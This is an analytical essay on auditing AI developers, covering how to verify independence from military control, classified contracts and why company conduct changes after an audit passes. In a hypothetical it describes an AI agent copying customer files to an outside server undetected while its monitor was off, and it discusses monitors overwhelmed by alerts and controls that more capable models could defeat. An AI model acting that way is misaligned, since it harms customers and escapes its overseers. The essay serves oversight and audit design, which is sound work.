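The refusal clause resembles a real request. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A customer can reasonably ask for that, but an inspector would want to know what OpenAI agreed to, whether any change affected only the military's copy, and who could later decide that the model still refused too often.

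Inspectors also need to see the resellers' contracts. OpenAI had a ban on military use in 2023, but the Pentagon could reach its models through Microsoft's Azure service, which had different policies, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic*, which relays reporting by Wired. An inspector who read only OpenAI's own contracts could have concluded that the company had no military users.

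Toh and Mullins write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that the Pentagon's deals with other AI firms since its break with Anthropic appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. To show that the Pentagon controls the developers themselves, inspectors would need to find a contract clause that applies to the developers' other work.

### Computing time, revenue and staff

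Suppose an American developer called Rowan gets 4 percent of its revenue from armed forces, including sales through resellers. Last year it used 392 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), of which 47 million, or 12 percent, were for armed forces. Of those, 39 million were used to train models that the army had ordered, which was 30 percent of the 130 million chip-hours Rowan used for training and research. Armed forces therefore account for a much larger share of the computing that determines what Rowan builds next than of its revenue.

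The computing share depends on how the inspectors treat general models. If Rowan trains a model for general use and the army later buys access, it would be misleading to count all of the training as military, or none of it. The inspectors could report a range. The low end would count only the jobs that the army ordered, and the high end would add a portion of general training proportional to the army's share of use.

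The inspectors also list everyone at the company with a past or present military post. The important cases are people whom an armed force still pays, can recall to duty or can discipline, especially if they have a say over releases.

A company's ties to retired officers are weaker evidence of military control, because the officers often influence the military on the company's behalf. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* (2026) describes how retired generals and defence officials helped Rhombus, an AI firm, sell its tools to the US military. This is a good reason to check military purchasing for conflicts of interest, but it doesn't show that the military directed Rhombus.

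### Requests the company refused

Inspectors should ask the company for a list of every request it received from an armed force in the past two years and what it did about each one. They can check the list against calendars, visitor logs and messages, because the most sensitive requests may never have reached the contracts team.

A refusal that hurt the company is the best evidence of independence, as when Anthropic kept two prohibitions in February 2026 and lost its Pentagon business. But it is evidence only about that kind of request. If Rowan once declined to lend the army two engineers, inspectors would still know little about whether it could refuse to delay a model. A company and a ministry could also stage a few trivial refusals if they knew that inspectors would count them.

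The inspectors can compare how often Rowan agrees to requests from the army and from other customers. Suppose it agreed to 18 of the army's last 20 requests for changes to a model, but to only 6 of 20 from commercial customers of similar size. The difference might be because the army paid for the changes or asked for easier ones, so the inspectors would have to read the requests side by side.

They should also look for decisions that changed without any recorded request, such as a research paper withdrawn or a safety rule relaxed soon after a meeting with defence officials. Some of these will be coincidences. If Rowan's managers meet defence officials every fortnight, every company decision falls within two weeks of a meeting.

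### Why absence is harder to prove

No document can prove that a company is free of military control, although a single signed clause can prove that the military controls it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of varied evidence to prove that it lacks one. Similarly, an organisation can give a credible account of what one team does and still struggle to show that no other team is doing something forbidden.

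Verifiers can start from a declaration by the party they are inspecting. Rowan could sign a list of all its owners, defence contracts, military staff and requests, and agree that a material omission counts as a failed audit. Inspectors would then only have to find a material omission, which is much easier than proving what the omitted item was for. Verifiers also search for omissions using sources that the declaring party didn't supply.

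Inspectors can also test the claim by tracking a resource that exists in a known and limited quantity, such as the company's chips. The more chips they can account for, the smaller any hidden project must be.

Harack and colleagues write about agreements between states, and they make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. A company that wants to prove its independence may cooperate more than a state with something to hide. But it may also be legally required to keep quiet, in which case its willingness to cooperate doesn't help much.

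### Interviews and staff protection

Researchers disagree about how much employees can help with verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and can verify a wide range of claims. Harack and colleagues think these methods work when the stakes are low but have severe limits when the stakes are high. An organisation with a serious secret can share it only with loyal people, keep those people away from inspectors, or threaten their families.

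Both could be right about an AI developer. If a general were deciding Rowan's releases, dozens of engineers would notice the odd delays, and some would probably talk. A classified programme with twelve carefully chosen staff is much closer to what Harack and colleagues worry about.

One proposed whistleblower scheme would reveal as little as possible. Everyone in a designated group would regularly visit a neutral, secure place and answer yes or no to a question about compliance, and both sides would see only the combined result. At Rowan, the question might be whether anyone from an armed force had told the employee what to build or withhold. This would protect individuals better than an interview, because every member of the group would make the same visit. It wouldn't help if the people who knew about the instructions weren't in the group, or if they believed the company could work out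 who had answered yes. For staff on secret programmes, even a yes might disclose classified information, so the government would have to permit the question first.

### Computing records and inspection that shields secrets

Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator records what its chips did, lets a verifier check the record, and then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. One way to check the record is to rerun some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust.

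Rowan has 50,000 chips, which could have run for 438 million chip-hours in the year. Its records show 392 million in use and 31 million lost to idle time and repairs. That leaves 15 million chip-hours, or 3.4 percent, unaccounted for, which is equivalent to about 1,700 chips running all year. Even a perfect account would only limit how large a hidden project could be. It would not rule out military control, since a general can order a company to postpone a release without using any computing time.

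Some of the declared work will be secret. Harack and colleagues propose ways to check it without handing over the contents, based on a cryptographic commitment. The company records a short digital fingerprint of its data. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but it will no longer match if the company later changes them. Inspectors could then examine the data inside a secure facility that both sides had verified. They could do this after an agreed delay, because an army might accept a check on last year's operations that it would never allow on current ones.

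Nobody has yet built such a system. Harack and colleagues think that, with serious effort, rules on computing in data centres could become verifiable within a few years, but they expect AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to check. But an audit of independence only needs to establish who decided that Rowan would supply its model for use in a drone, not what the drone does with it.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes a cruder method, whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, question staff, and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records. The inspections are meant to enforce a slowdown in AI development, but access to messages would be even more useful for testing military control, because pressure on an executive is more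 likely to appear in a chat than in a contract.

The commentary argues that the loss of secrets matters less because rival states can already steal most of what AI companies know. That may be true of training methods, but a defence ministry is unlikely to accept this argument about its own plans. Whole-lab inspection might be possible if it left out classified systems, at least with inspectors from the company's own country.

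### The comparison with nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most obvious precedent because it checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools. The agency compares what a state reports with what its own inspectors collect and with other information, such as news reports and what other states volunteer. Krawec credits this cross-checking with making the system work.

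She rates a database of public information as the most feasible tool for AI, because nobody needs a company's permission to build one. The IAEA collects news, government publications, company announcements and scientific papers for its database twice a day, and analysts then confirm or discard each entry. A version for military ties could add procurement notices and job advertisements. If Rowan declared no classified work but was advertising for six engineers with Top Secret clearances, inspectors could ask why the jobs required them.

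She rates an inventory of data-centre hardware as much less feasible, because no authority can demand one from every developer. It is modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that the IAEA uses to calculate whether any has gone missing. An auditor could still require such an inventory in its contract with a single company.

The calculation works for plutonium because a thief who takes 8 kilograms from a store leaves 8 kilograms less behind. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find. Civilian and military uses are also harder to tell apart with AI, because the same model can summarise patients' notes and lists of targets. With uranium, inspectors can measure the difference. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons material typically contains about 90 percent.

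The IAEA also checks where nuclear material went, not who gives the plant's managers their orders, so a reactor that a government runs directly can pass. Its fullest checks apply to states that have promised to have no nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, accept inspections only at sites they have offered. So even the IAEA, which runs the strongest system for detecting military diversion, has little experience of inspecting the military programmes of the two countries that matter most here.

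### Classified contracts

Classified contracts are the main obstacle to this kind of audit, because they can hide the money, the computing time, the names of the people involved and the clause that determines whether the developer is independent of the military.

A government may refuse to show a contract even when the contract gives it no control over the developer. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. An American official who withholds Rowan's contract may be hiding the government's power over Rowan's releases, or may only want to protect the name of a surveillance programme. The inspectors should therefore record the contract as missing evidence.

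Even an inspector with a clearance may not see all of a developer's secret work, because governments split it into compartments. The inspector might read the three contracts that Rowan's security officer produces and never learn of a fourth. Totals can help reveal missing contracts. If 40 employees hold clearances and the contracts account for only 28 of them, Rowan should explain what the other 12 do. It should also explain any locked rooms or income that don't match a contract.

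When the inspectors and officials settle in advance what may be shared, they could go as far as fixing the exact wording. The cleared inspectors might choose from a short list of sentences:

- The contract gives the government no power over the company's other models, releases or publications.
- The contract gives the government such a power, which covers releases (or refusals, or publications).
- The inspectors read the contract but may not report what they found.
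- The inspectors did not see the whole contract.

Officials who approve the sentences in advance can't soften them to suit the finding. They could still insist on "may not report" whenever the truth was awkward, but readers would soon learn to treat that sentence as bad news. A defence ministry that foresaw this might demand that sentence for every contract, good or bad, and readers would then learn nothing from it.

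### The November 2026 order on contractors and Congress

A government can influence what a company discloses without classifying anything. On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on what federal contractors may tell Congress. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026), contractors and subcontractors must "immediately" notify the White House and the agencies they work for of any congressional request about their communications or work with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential. Agencies must consider penalties for those that don't comply, including ending their contracts and barring them from new ones.

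Arnold & Porter reads the order as covering only requests from Congress, which would give the government no say over what a company tells a private auditor. MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* adds that the order doesn't ban contractors from talking to Congress. The administration says the order protects confidentiality and avoids duplicated legal work, and officials do need to speak frankly with their suppliers.

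Even so, the order is good evidence that the executive branch wants influence over what contractors disclose, and will put their federal business at risk to get it. Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026), from another law firm, points out that officials have no deadline for reviewing a request and that the order doesn't expressly protect a company from a charge of contempt of Congress. The timing also matters because Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, as The National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) notes. The article quotes Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, calling the order "totally unprecedented and blatantly unlawful", and the courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

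If a company supplies the Pentagon, the agency giving the instructions could be the Pentagon itself. Like other powers that cover every company, the order counts as military control only once it has changed a decision, for instance if the Pentagon used it to make Rowan withhold a document it would otherwise have handed over. Inspectors should ask for every notice the company sent under the order and every instruction it received.

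### A proposal for a neutral auditor

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, by a former Google DeepMind employee, is the most detailed published plan for checking how governments use a company's AI. Under the plan, the AI may not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, or be used for bulk profiling of people who aren't already under individual investigation. If a government wants "all lawful use", the company's lawyers and cleared reviewers must see the legal memos that justify the intended uses. A neutral auditor accepted by both sides then verifies compliance.

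This auditor would check what the government does with the AI, so Rowan could comply with both limits and still let the army postpone its releases. The plan's way of handling secrets is still useful for an audit of independence. Two or three cleared members of a seven-person review body would read the classified details and give their colleagues an unclassified summary of their judgment and reasoning. If the others doubted the summary, they could vote to have another cleared person, possibly from outside the company, write a second one. An annual report to the company's AI staff would state how often classification had prevented a full review.

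The plan assumes the government cannot classify these summaries because they are the company's own work. That seems optimistic, because under US rules a paraphrase of classified information is normally classified too. The plan anticipates a dispute, though, and would give the reviewer an outside lawyer and suspend the duty to report if that lawyer confirmed a real legal risk.

The plan relies heavily on trust. The company and the government must both accept the auditor, so the government can reject anyone it expects to be difficult. The company also can't monitor its models on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. The plan therefore keeps targeting and profiling off those systems, and supplies them only with narrow models whose other abilities the company has tried to remove. Nobody outside the military could see whether soldiers restored those abilities, though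 the hope is that doing so would be more trouble than it was worth.

The review body can't block a contract, either. If executives override its objections, the AI staff learn how many times this happened but not why, and the company can use legal privilege to decide what outsiders see. These concessions are meant to make the plan acceptable to a company's sales and legal departments. According to the document, no major cloud provider has adopted anything comparable.

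### How much a clean result should reassure

The strength of a clean audit as evidence of independence depends mostly on how often the audit would catch hidden control. Suppose armed forces secretly control 20 percent of companies like Rowan, and the audit wrongly flags 5 percent of the independent ones. Out of 1,000 such companies, 200 are secretly controlled and 800 are independent, and 760 of those 800 pass.

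| Share of hidden control that the audit detects | Controlled companies that pass | All companies that pass | Chance of hidden control after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 780 | 2.6% |
| 60% | 80 | 840 | 9.5% |
| 20% | 160 | 920 | 17% |

If *p* is the chance of hidden control before the audit, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance of hidden control after the developer passes is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

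Passing the weakest audit lowers the chance that a company is under military control only from 20 to 17 percent. That audit would correctly flag 40 controlled companies and wrongly flag 40 independent ones, so half of its flags would be correct. About 82 percent of the strongest audit's flags would be correct.

The final estimate also depends on the initial one. A Chinese official who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the Pentagon controlled Rowan would still put the chance at about 30 percent after Rowan passed the middle audit.

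Nobody knows the real rate at which inspectors detect military control. Organisers could estimate it by building the files of an imaginary company, planting signs of military control and seeing how many teams of inspectors find them. The estimate would probably be too high, because organisers can only plant tricks they have thought of. The rate will also differ between channels of control. Inspectors might find nine in ten hidden shareholdings but only one in five unrecorded telephone calls, so a single figure for the whole audit would hide its weakest part.

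### Wording an honest conclusion

"Rowan is independent of the military" claims more than any of these methods can support. "We found no evidence of military control" is accurate but could describe a thorough search or a lazy one. A better conclusion states what the inspectors examined, what they couldn't see and what kinds of control they would probably have missed. For Rowan it might read:

> In the records they saw for 2026, the inspectors found no sign that any armed force or defence ministry could decide what Rowan built, released, refused or disclosed. This does not establish that Rowan is independent of the military. The inspectors traced 91 percent of Rowan's votes to named people, read all eleven of its unclassified defence contracts and interviewed 60 employees in private. Armed forces provided 4 percent of revenue and used 12 percent of computing time. Rowan could not account for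 3.4 percent of its computing capacity. A cleared inspector read two classified contracts and found no government power over the company's other work. Because the Defense Department refused access to a third contract and Rowan did not explain the duties of 12 employees who hold clearances, the inspectors reach no conclusion about control through classified work. They would probably have found a contractual right to delay a release, unless it was in a contract they did not see, but probably not a spoken instruction to a senior executive.

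## Why conduct changes after a company passes

An audit conclusion describes a period that is already over. Inspectors could report accurately on Rowan's records for 2026, and Rowan could still sign a contract in January 2027 that lets an army delay its releases. When something goes wrong after a pass, the audit may have failed, the company may have changed after the inspectors left, or the audit may never have covered what went wrong.

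### Three explanations for the same failure

Imagine that inspectors approved a developer's monitoring of its AI agents in March. In September an agent copies customer files to an outside server, and for nine days nobody notices, because no monitor was watching it. Any of these could have happened:

- The monitor had been off since January, and the inspectors accepted a diagram that showed it working. The audit missed a fault.
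- The monitor worked in March, but an engineer switched it off in June to speed up a project. The company changed.
- The agent was running in a partner's data centre, which the inspectors had agreed to leave out. The audit never covered it.

When a company fails after passing an audit, customers can't tell whether its conduct changed afterward or the inspectors overlooked or accepted a problem that already existed. The inspectors and the company's managers may know, but both have an interest in the answer. The inspectors would prefer to blame a later change, while the managers would prefer to say that the inspectors saw everything and raised no objection, so the evidence has to come from before the failure.

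It needs to determine whether the inspectors had agreed to examine the system and, if so, whether the fault already existed when they finished collecting evidence.

| What happened | Record that would show it | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The audit missed a fault | Evidence that the fault existed during the inspection, and the inspectors' notes on what they checked | The inspectors, and the company if it misled them |
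| The company changed | A dated copy of the working control, and a later entry showing who changed it | The company's managers |
| The audit never covered it | The signed scope, including the list of systems left out | Whoever agreed the scope, and anyone who described the pass as covering more |

In this example, a copy of the monitor's settings that the inspectors saved in March would settle most of the argument. If the only records are the company's own logs, and it deletes them after 90 days, by late September nobody can tell whether the monitor was switched off in early June or in January.

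Auditors aren't always to blame for missing a fault, because some audits could not have found it. Brundage and colleagues describe what auditors should be able to detect at each of four assurance levels. At the lowest, they can find glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not between its documents and what its staff do. At the second level, they work for months from direct evidence and should catch sloppy practice in the areas they examine. They would still miss a secret training run, since they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The company would therefore bear most of the blame for a secret run discovered after a second-level audit, but the auditors would bear more of it if they had failed to notice staff routinely skipping a test in an area they sampled.

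### Two disasters soon after a certificate

On 11 September 2012, a fire destroyed the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. In a later order, Justice Sayeed of the Sindh High Court put the toll at 259 workers dead and 55 injured. The Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory 22 days before the fire, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*. The certificate was for SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety.

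Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that month that the fire department had found "serious violations" of building and safety rules at the factory, and had criticised provincial bodies for not checking on them. According to The Express Tribune's *Baldia factory fire*, a government tribunal blamed both the owners and officials, and noted several earlier fires there. Clean Clothes Campaign, which later joined a complaint against RINA, summarises a federal report in its *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. The report found no fire alarms, two permanently locked exits on the second floor, and an illegal wooden mezzanine that burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

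Investigators disagree about whether the doors were locked. A later joint investigation concluded from survivors' statements that none had been, according to Aaj News' *Baldia factory arson*. The same investigation blamed arsonists, and a court sentenced two men to death. Pakistan's Supreme Court overturned their convictions in June 2026 because the prosecution hadn't proved its case, according to Dawn's *State bound to protect life, enforce law, carry out fair probe*. Usama (2026), in *Baldia factory fire case*, adds that the forensic evidence did not prove that anyone had used chemicals to start the fire. The fire department had thought a short circuit likely, but admitted that it lacked the means to determine the cause.

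The certification auditors almost certainly missed the mezzanine and the lack of alarms, or saw them and passed the factory anyway, because both problems are very unlikely to have appeared within 22 days. The doors are less certain, because a manager can unlock a door for an inspector and lock it again the next morning. If somebody did start the fire deliberately, an audit of working conditions could hardly have prevented that, although alarms and clear stairs would have given people more time to get out. One disaster can therefore involve more than one of the three explanations, but this one is best described as a fault that the audit missed.

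RINA denies wrongdoing. According to the OECD, it told the Italian National Contact Point, which handles complaints against multinational companies, that it had followed the accreditation rules. If that is true, the rules allowed a dangerous factory to pass. In *Italy* (2020), the Contact Point recommended that RINA improve its certification work and make a humanitarian gesture to the victims "without any implication in terms of liability". The Contact Point won't publish its conciliator's report, which might have helped outsiders judge the audit, because RINA did not agree to publication.

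The second disaster happened near Brumadinho in Brazil, where a dam holding waste from an iron mine collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. The mining company Vale owned the dam. On 26 September 2018, 121 days before the collapse, the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had signed a declaration through its Brazilian subsidiary that the dam was stable.

Engineers express a dam's stability as a safety factor, its strength divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor below 1 should fail. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for the most worrying condition, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale in 2022, alleging that it had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023, so the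 allegations never went to trial.

The dam had not changed much between the declaration and the collapse. Vale had stopped adding waste in 2016. Engineers hired by Vale's lawyers later concluded that the dam was steep, wet and already close to failure, and that slow internal movement and rain were enough to bring it down. Rain did fall after the inspectors signed, but a stability declaration is of little use in Brazil if it holds only in dry weather. So this was also a fault that the audit missed, but this time the auditors had already calculated the number that should have worried them and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

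Neither case shows how often audits miss faults, because people remember the certificates that came just before a disaster. A short interval between certificate and disaster makes it more likely that the audit missed a fault, since there was less time for anything to change. Over a year, change becomes a much better explanation. If six independent causes each had a 5 percent chance of making a conclusion out of date within a year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶). The real causes aren't independent, because a company under pressure from competitors is also more likely to tolerate exceptions.

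### Preparing for the inspectors

A company that knows when its auditors will arrive can spend the month before clearing old alerts, updating documents and reminding everybody to follow the rules. Some of this work does lasting good, such as deleting unused accounts that a thief could otherwise use later. But staff may also start reading every alert carefully and then stop when the auditors leave.

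The best evidence on how people behave around inspectors comes from American hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits them, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months. They spend about a week watching how staff wash their hands, handle medicines and keep records. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys*, asked whether fewer patients died during these visits.

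"Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals" used records of Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compared 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks with 1,462,339 admissions in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and counted how many patients died within 30 days. The two groups had similar patients, reasons for admission and procedures.

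| Hospitals | Deaths within 30 days, other weeks | Deaths within 30 days, inspection weeks | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.21% | 7.03% | −0.12 points (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% | −0.38 points (−0.74 to −0.03) |

A difference of 0.12 percentage points is roughly one fewer death per 830 admissions. Across the inspection weeks, that would be about 290 fewer deaths, though the confidence interval runs from about 25 to 540. To see whether chance could explain the result, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5 percent of the changes from the shuffled dates.

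The researchers suspect that staff were more vigilant because somebody was watching, but they had no direct measure of this. They found no significant difference in infections with *Clostridium difficile*, deaths from cardiac arrest in hospital or broader measures of patient safety. Miller points out in *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School, that the improvement therefore didn't seem to come from the things inspectors look at. It also faded soon after the inspectors left.

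AcademyHealth notes that unannounced visits make a causal explanation more likely, because their timing is close to random, but that an observational study can't prove one. The confidence interval also comes very close to zero. The study does not show that hospitals were hiding faults. Because nobody knew the dates, it also can't measure how much a company improves when it has a month to prepare. I expect that effect to be larger, but that is a guess.

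An AI developer's annual audit under the Illinois Act will probably come at about the same time each year. Suppose the approvals from the four weeks before the visit are all complete, but a third of those from the previous summer have no test report. In an audit meant to cover the whole year, inspectors who sampled only those four weeks would have missed an existing fault. The company's conduct would have changed in a different case, where inspectors sampled the whole year and found good practice throughout, and staff became careless only after the visit.

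### Competition and Anthropic's promise to pause

A safety rule is harder for a company to follow when a rival is about to release a better model. Three weeks of testing may seem reasonable in a quiet month but hard to accept in the week after a competitor's launch. Managers can then break the rule, which a later audit might catch, or rewrite it, which leaves no violation to find.

From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it not to train or deploy more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic openly dropped that commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would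 lose its ability to do useful safety research. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* quotes Anthropic's chief scientist as saying that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

That commentary says the change "gutted the central safeguard" of Anthropic's policy, and treats this as evidence that companies enforce their own rules when it is convenient. It calls for outside oversight bodies that can make binding decisions, and presents Meta's Oversight Board as a model. Its author is a founding member of that board, and so has some stake in the proposal.

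A promise to pause is easy to keep when no competitor is close. The critics have a good point that it matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. But they don't answer Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company could leave the world no safer. The promise may have been a poor way to reduce the danger, but people who relied on it still lost something when Anthropic withdrew it.

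This was a policy change. An inspector could have correctly found in January that Anthropic was keeping its promise, and readers would still have learned little about what the company would do in March.

The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum over military use. The timing may well be a coincidence, because Anthropic's stated reasons concern competition and the limits of acting alone, and the company was refusing the Pentagon's demand that same week. An inspector could check when staff wrote the drafts and who asked for each change.

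### Looser limits on military work

Three other developers had already loosened their rules on military use, within about thirteen months of each other. The table is based on their published policies and announcements.

| Company and date | Earlier limit | What changed | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No use for "military and warfare" | It removed the general ban but kept bans on developing weapons and harming people | Clearer rules, and room for national security work that fits its mission, such as cybersecurity |
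| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage use of its Llama models | It made them available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors | American open models should support US security and set the global standard |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | It removed its list of applications it would not pursue, and promised human oversight and respect for international law | Global competition in AI, which it thinks democracies should lead |

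These changes differ in size. OpenAI still had a rule against weapons, while Meta made an exception for particular customers and kept its ban for everyone else. Google replaced a list of prohibited uses with broader principles that leave more to its judgment. Outsiders will also find it much harder to check whether a particular surveillance system respects international law than whether Google is building a kind of surveillance system it has ruled out.

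No audit failed in any of these cases. An auditor who compared OpenAI's conduct with its policy could have passed the company both before and after the policy changed in January 2024, even though the company's promises were no longer the same. A reader who saw only the two passes would conclude that nothing had changed.

The changes also don't show that armed forces had taken control of these companies. Accepting a military customer moves a developer at most from the first step of the four-step scale to the second, though a developer that accepts military income can later come to depend on it. Competition may also have encouraged the later changes, because refusing military work puts a developer at a greater disadvantage, and does less to prevent that work, once its rivals have agreed to do it.

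### New owners, new leaders and governments

A new owner can appoint new directors, who can replace the chief executive and change how much the company spends on safety. Even if the safety framework stays the same, a new chief executive may never ask to see the test results, and staff will learn within a few months that nobody at the top reads them. Inspectors are less likely to notice this than a rewritten framework, which they will notice.

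A company's governance can change within days. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later the company announced that he would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Before the dismissal, an inspector might have reported that the board had the power to remove the chief executive. That was true on paper, but by the end of the month everyone at OpenAI knew that directors who used this power could lose their seats.

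A company can also lose an informal safeguard when a founder or senior researcher leaves. For example, a researcher may be able to delay a launch because her colleagues respect her judgment, although no rule gives her that power. If she resigns, the company may lose its only effective veto even though its formal structure has barely changed. Inspectors should therefore record which people each safeguard depends on.

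Governments can change a company's conduct through new laws, contracts or threats, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic. This pressure can improve safety, for example when a regulator's warning makes a careless company more careful. But a company under pressure may present the result as its own decision. If it relaxes a rule and cites "customer feedback", the public can't tell whether the feedback came from many small firms or from one military official.

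Sometimes a company wants to do what the government asks anyway, so its conduct changes without pressure from officials. Inspectors should be able to say that a rule changed without claiming to know why, because the change is usually much easier to prove than the motive.

### Exceptions that become normal

Many changes are never written into a policy document. For example, a manager might approve a release with two days less testing because the team is tired and the model is similar to the last one. If nothing bad happens, people judge the next request against the shorter test.

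If each release gets 10 percent less testing time than the one before, a company that began with 20 days will give its sixth release fewer than 12. This takes about 18 months at one major release every 110 days, the estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite. No manager has to make a large decision for this to happen, though nobody would have approved the full cut in one step.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier shuttle flights. Because those shuttles had returned safely, NASA came to accept damage that the original design did not allow. A team at an AI developer may be tempted to reason the same way, because it may skip a test many times before it meets a model that would have failed.

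Passing an audit can make a company less careful. Mökander (2023) warns in *Auditing of AI* that safety audits can turn into box-ticking and create a false sense of security that raises the risk of an accident. A manager who wants to waive a check can point out that the auditors were happy with the company's controls in March, even though they may have been happy because the company had never waived that check.

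It can be hard to tell whether a gradual change began before or after an audit. If the inspectors saw three exceptions and the company granted another 27 between the audit and the end of the year, the inspectors didn't miss those 27. But they may have missed a trend if each of the first three was larger than the one before. The dates and reasons for all 30 exceptions are more useful here than the total.

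### Models that outgrow the evidence

A conclusion can also become wrong while the company still follows every rule. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the surrounding software, and users change how they use them. Even a tiny change can be enough if the conclusion depended on what changed. For instance, testers might find that a model can't carry out a cyberattack because it can't do one of the steps, and the company might then give it a tool that does that step.

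Perhaps more often, the controls stay the same while the workload grows. Suppose a developer's monitors raise 200 alerts a week in March, and two employees divide them up, spending ten minutes on each. That takes about 33 hours, so the inspectors correctly report that staff review every alert. By September the developer runs ten times as many agents, and the monitors raise 2,000 alerts a week. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 333 hours, but two people working full time have only 80. They can still review every alert if they spend less than two and a half minutes on each, and the records will still show that all of them were reviewed.

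Better models can defeat a control even if the number of models stays the same, so the weak defences that METR found at four developers in early 2026 could become dangerous without anyone changing them. Under the three-way distinction, this still counts as a change at the company because the company trained the better models, even though nobody there relaxed a rule or behaved differently.

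## Keeping an audit finding current

Auditors should state in their report what would make each conclusion out of date. Brundage and colleagues call this "live certification". Auditors list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and downgrade the conclusion when one of them changes materially. Aviation authorities similarly require a company to apply for an amended approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. AI developers change far more often, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change should require auditors to return.

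### What each safeguard would catch

| Safeguard | Catches best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Nothing directly, but it stops people relying on an old conclusion | Anything that changes before the date |
| Duty to report material changes | New owners, contracts and policies | Changes that managers hide or consider minor |
| Scheduled follow-up | Lasting changes and unfinished repairs | Whatever the company can tidy up beforehand |
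| Unannounced visit | Careless daily practice | Short lapses between visits |
| Permanent presence | Gradual changes, and new models in internal use | Systems and meetings closed to the inspectors |
| Automatic records | Altered settings, wider permissions, disabled monitors | Spoken instructions |
| Protected reports from staff | Pressure from managers or officials, informal exceptions | Secrets that only a few loyal people know |

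An expiry date takes the least effort of these because it works even if nobody notices a change. One report can have several expiry dates. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and security once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and continuously monitoring fast-changing things like model settings. The White House Accord has nothing like this so far. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cover hiring an auditor and setting up controls, but not when the auditor has to return.

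*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes the most detailed reporting duty. Developers would tell the government every quarter how far they had automated their AI research, and would report any material change within four business days. The plan models this duty on the reports that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The duty covers only the automation of research, but the same four-day deadline would suit reports of a new owner or a defence contract.

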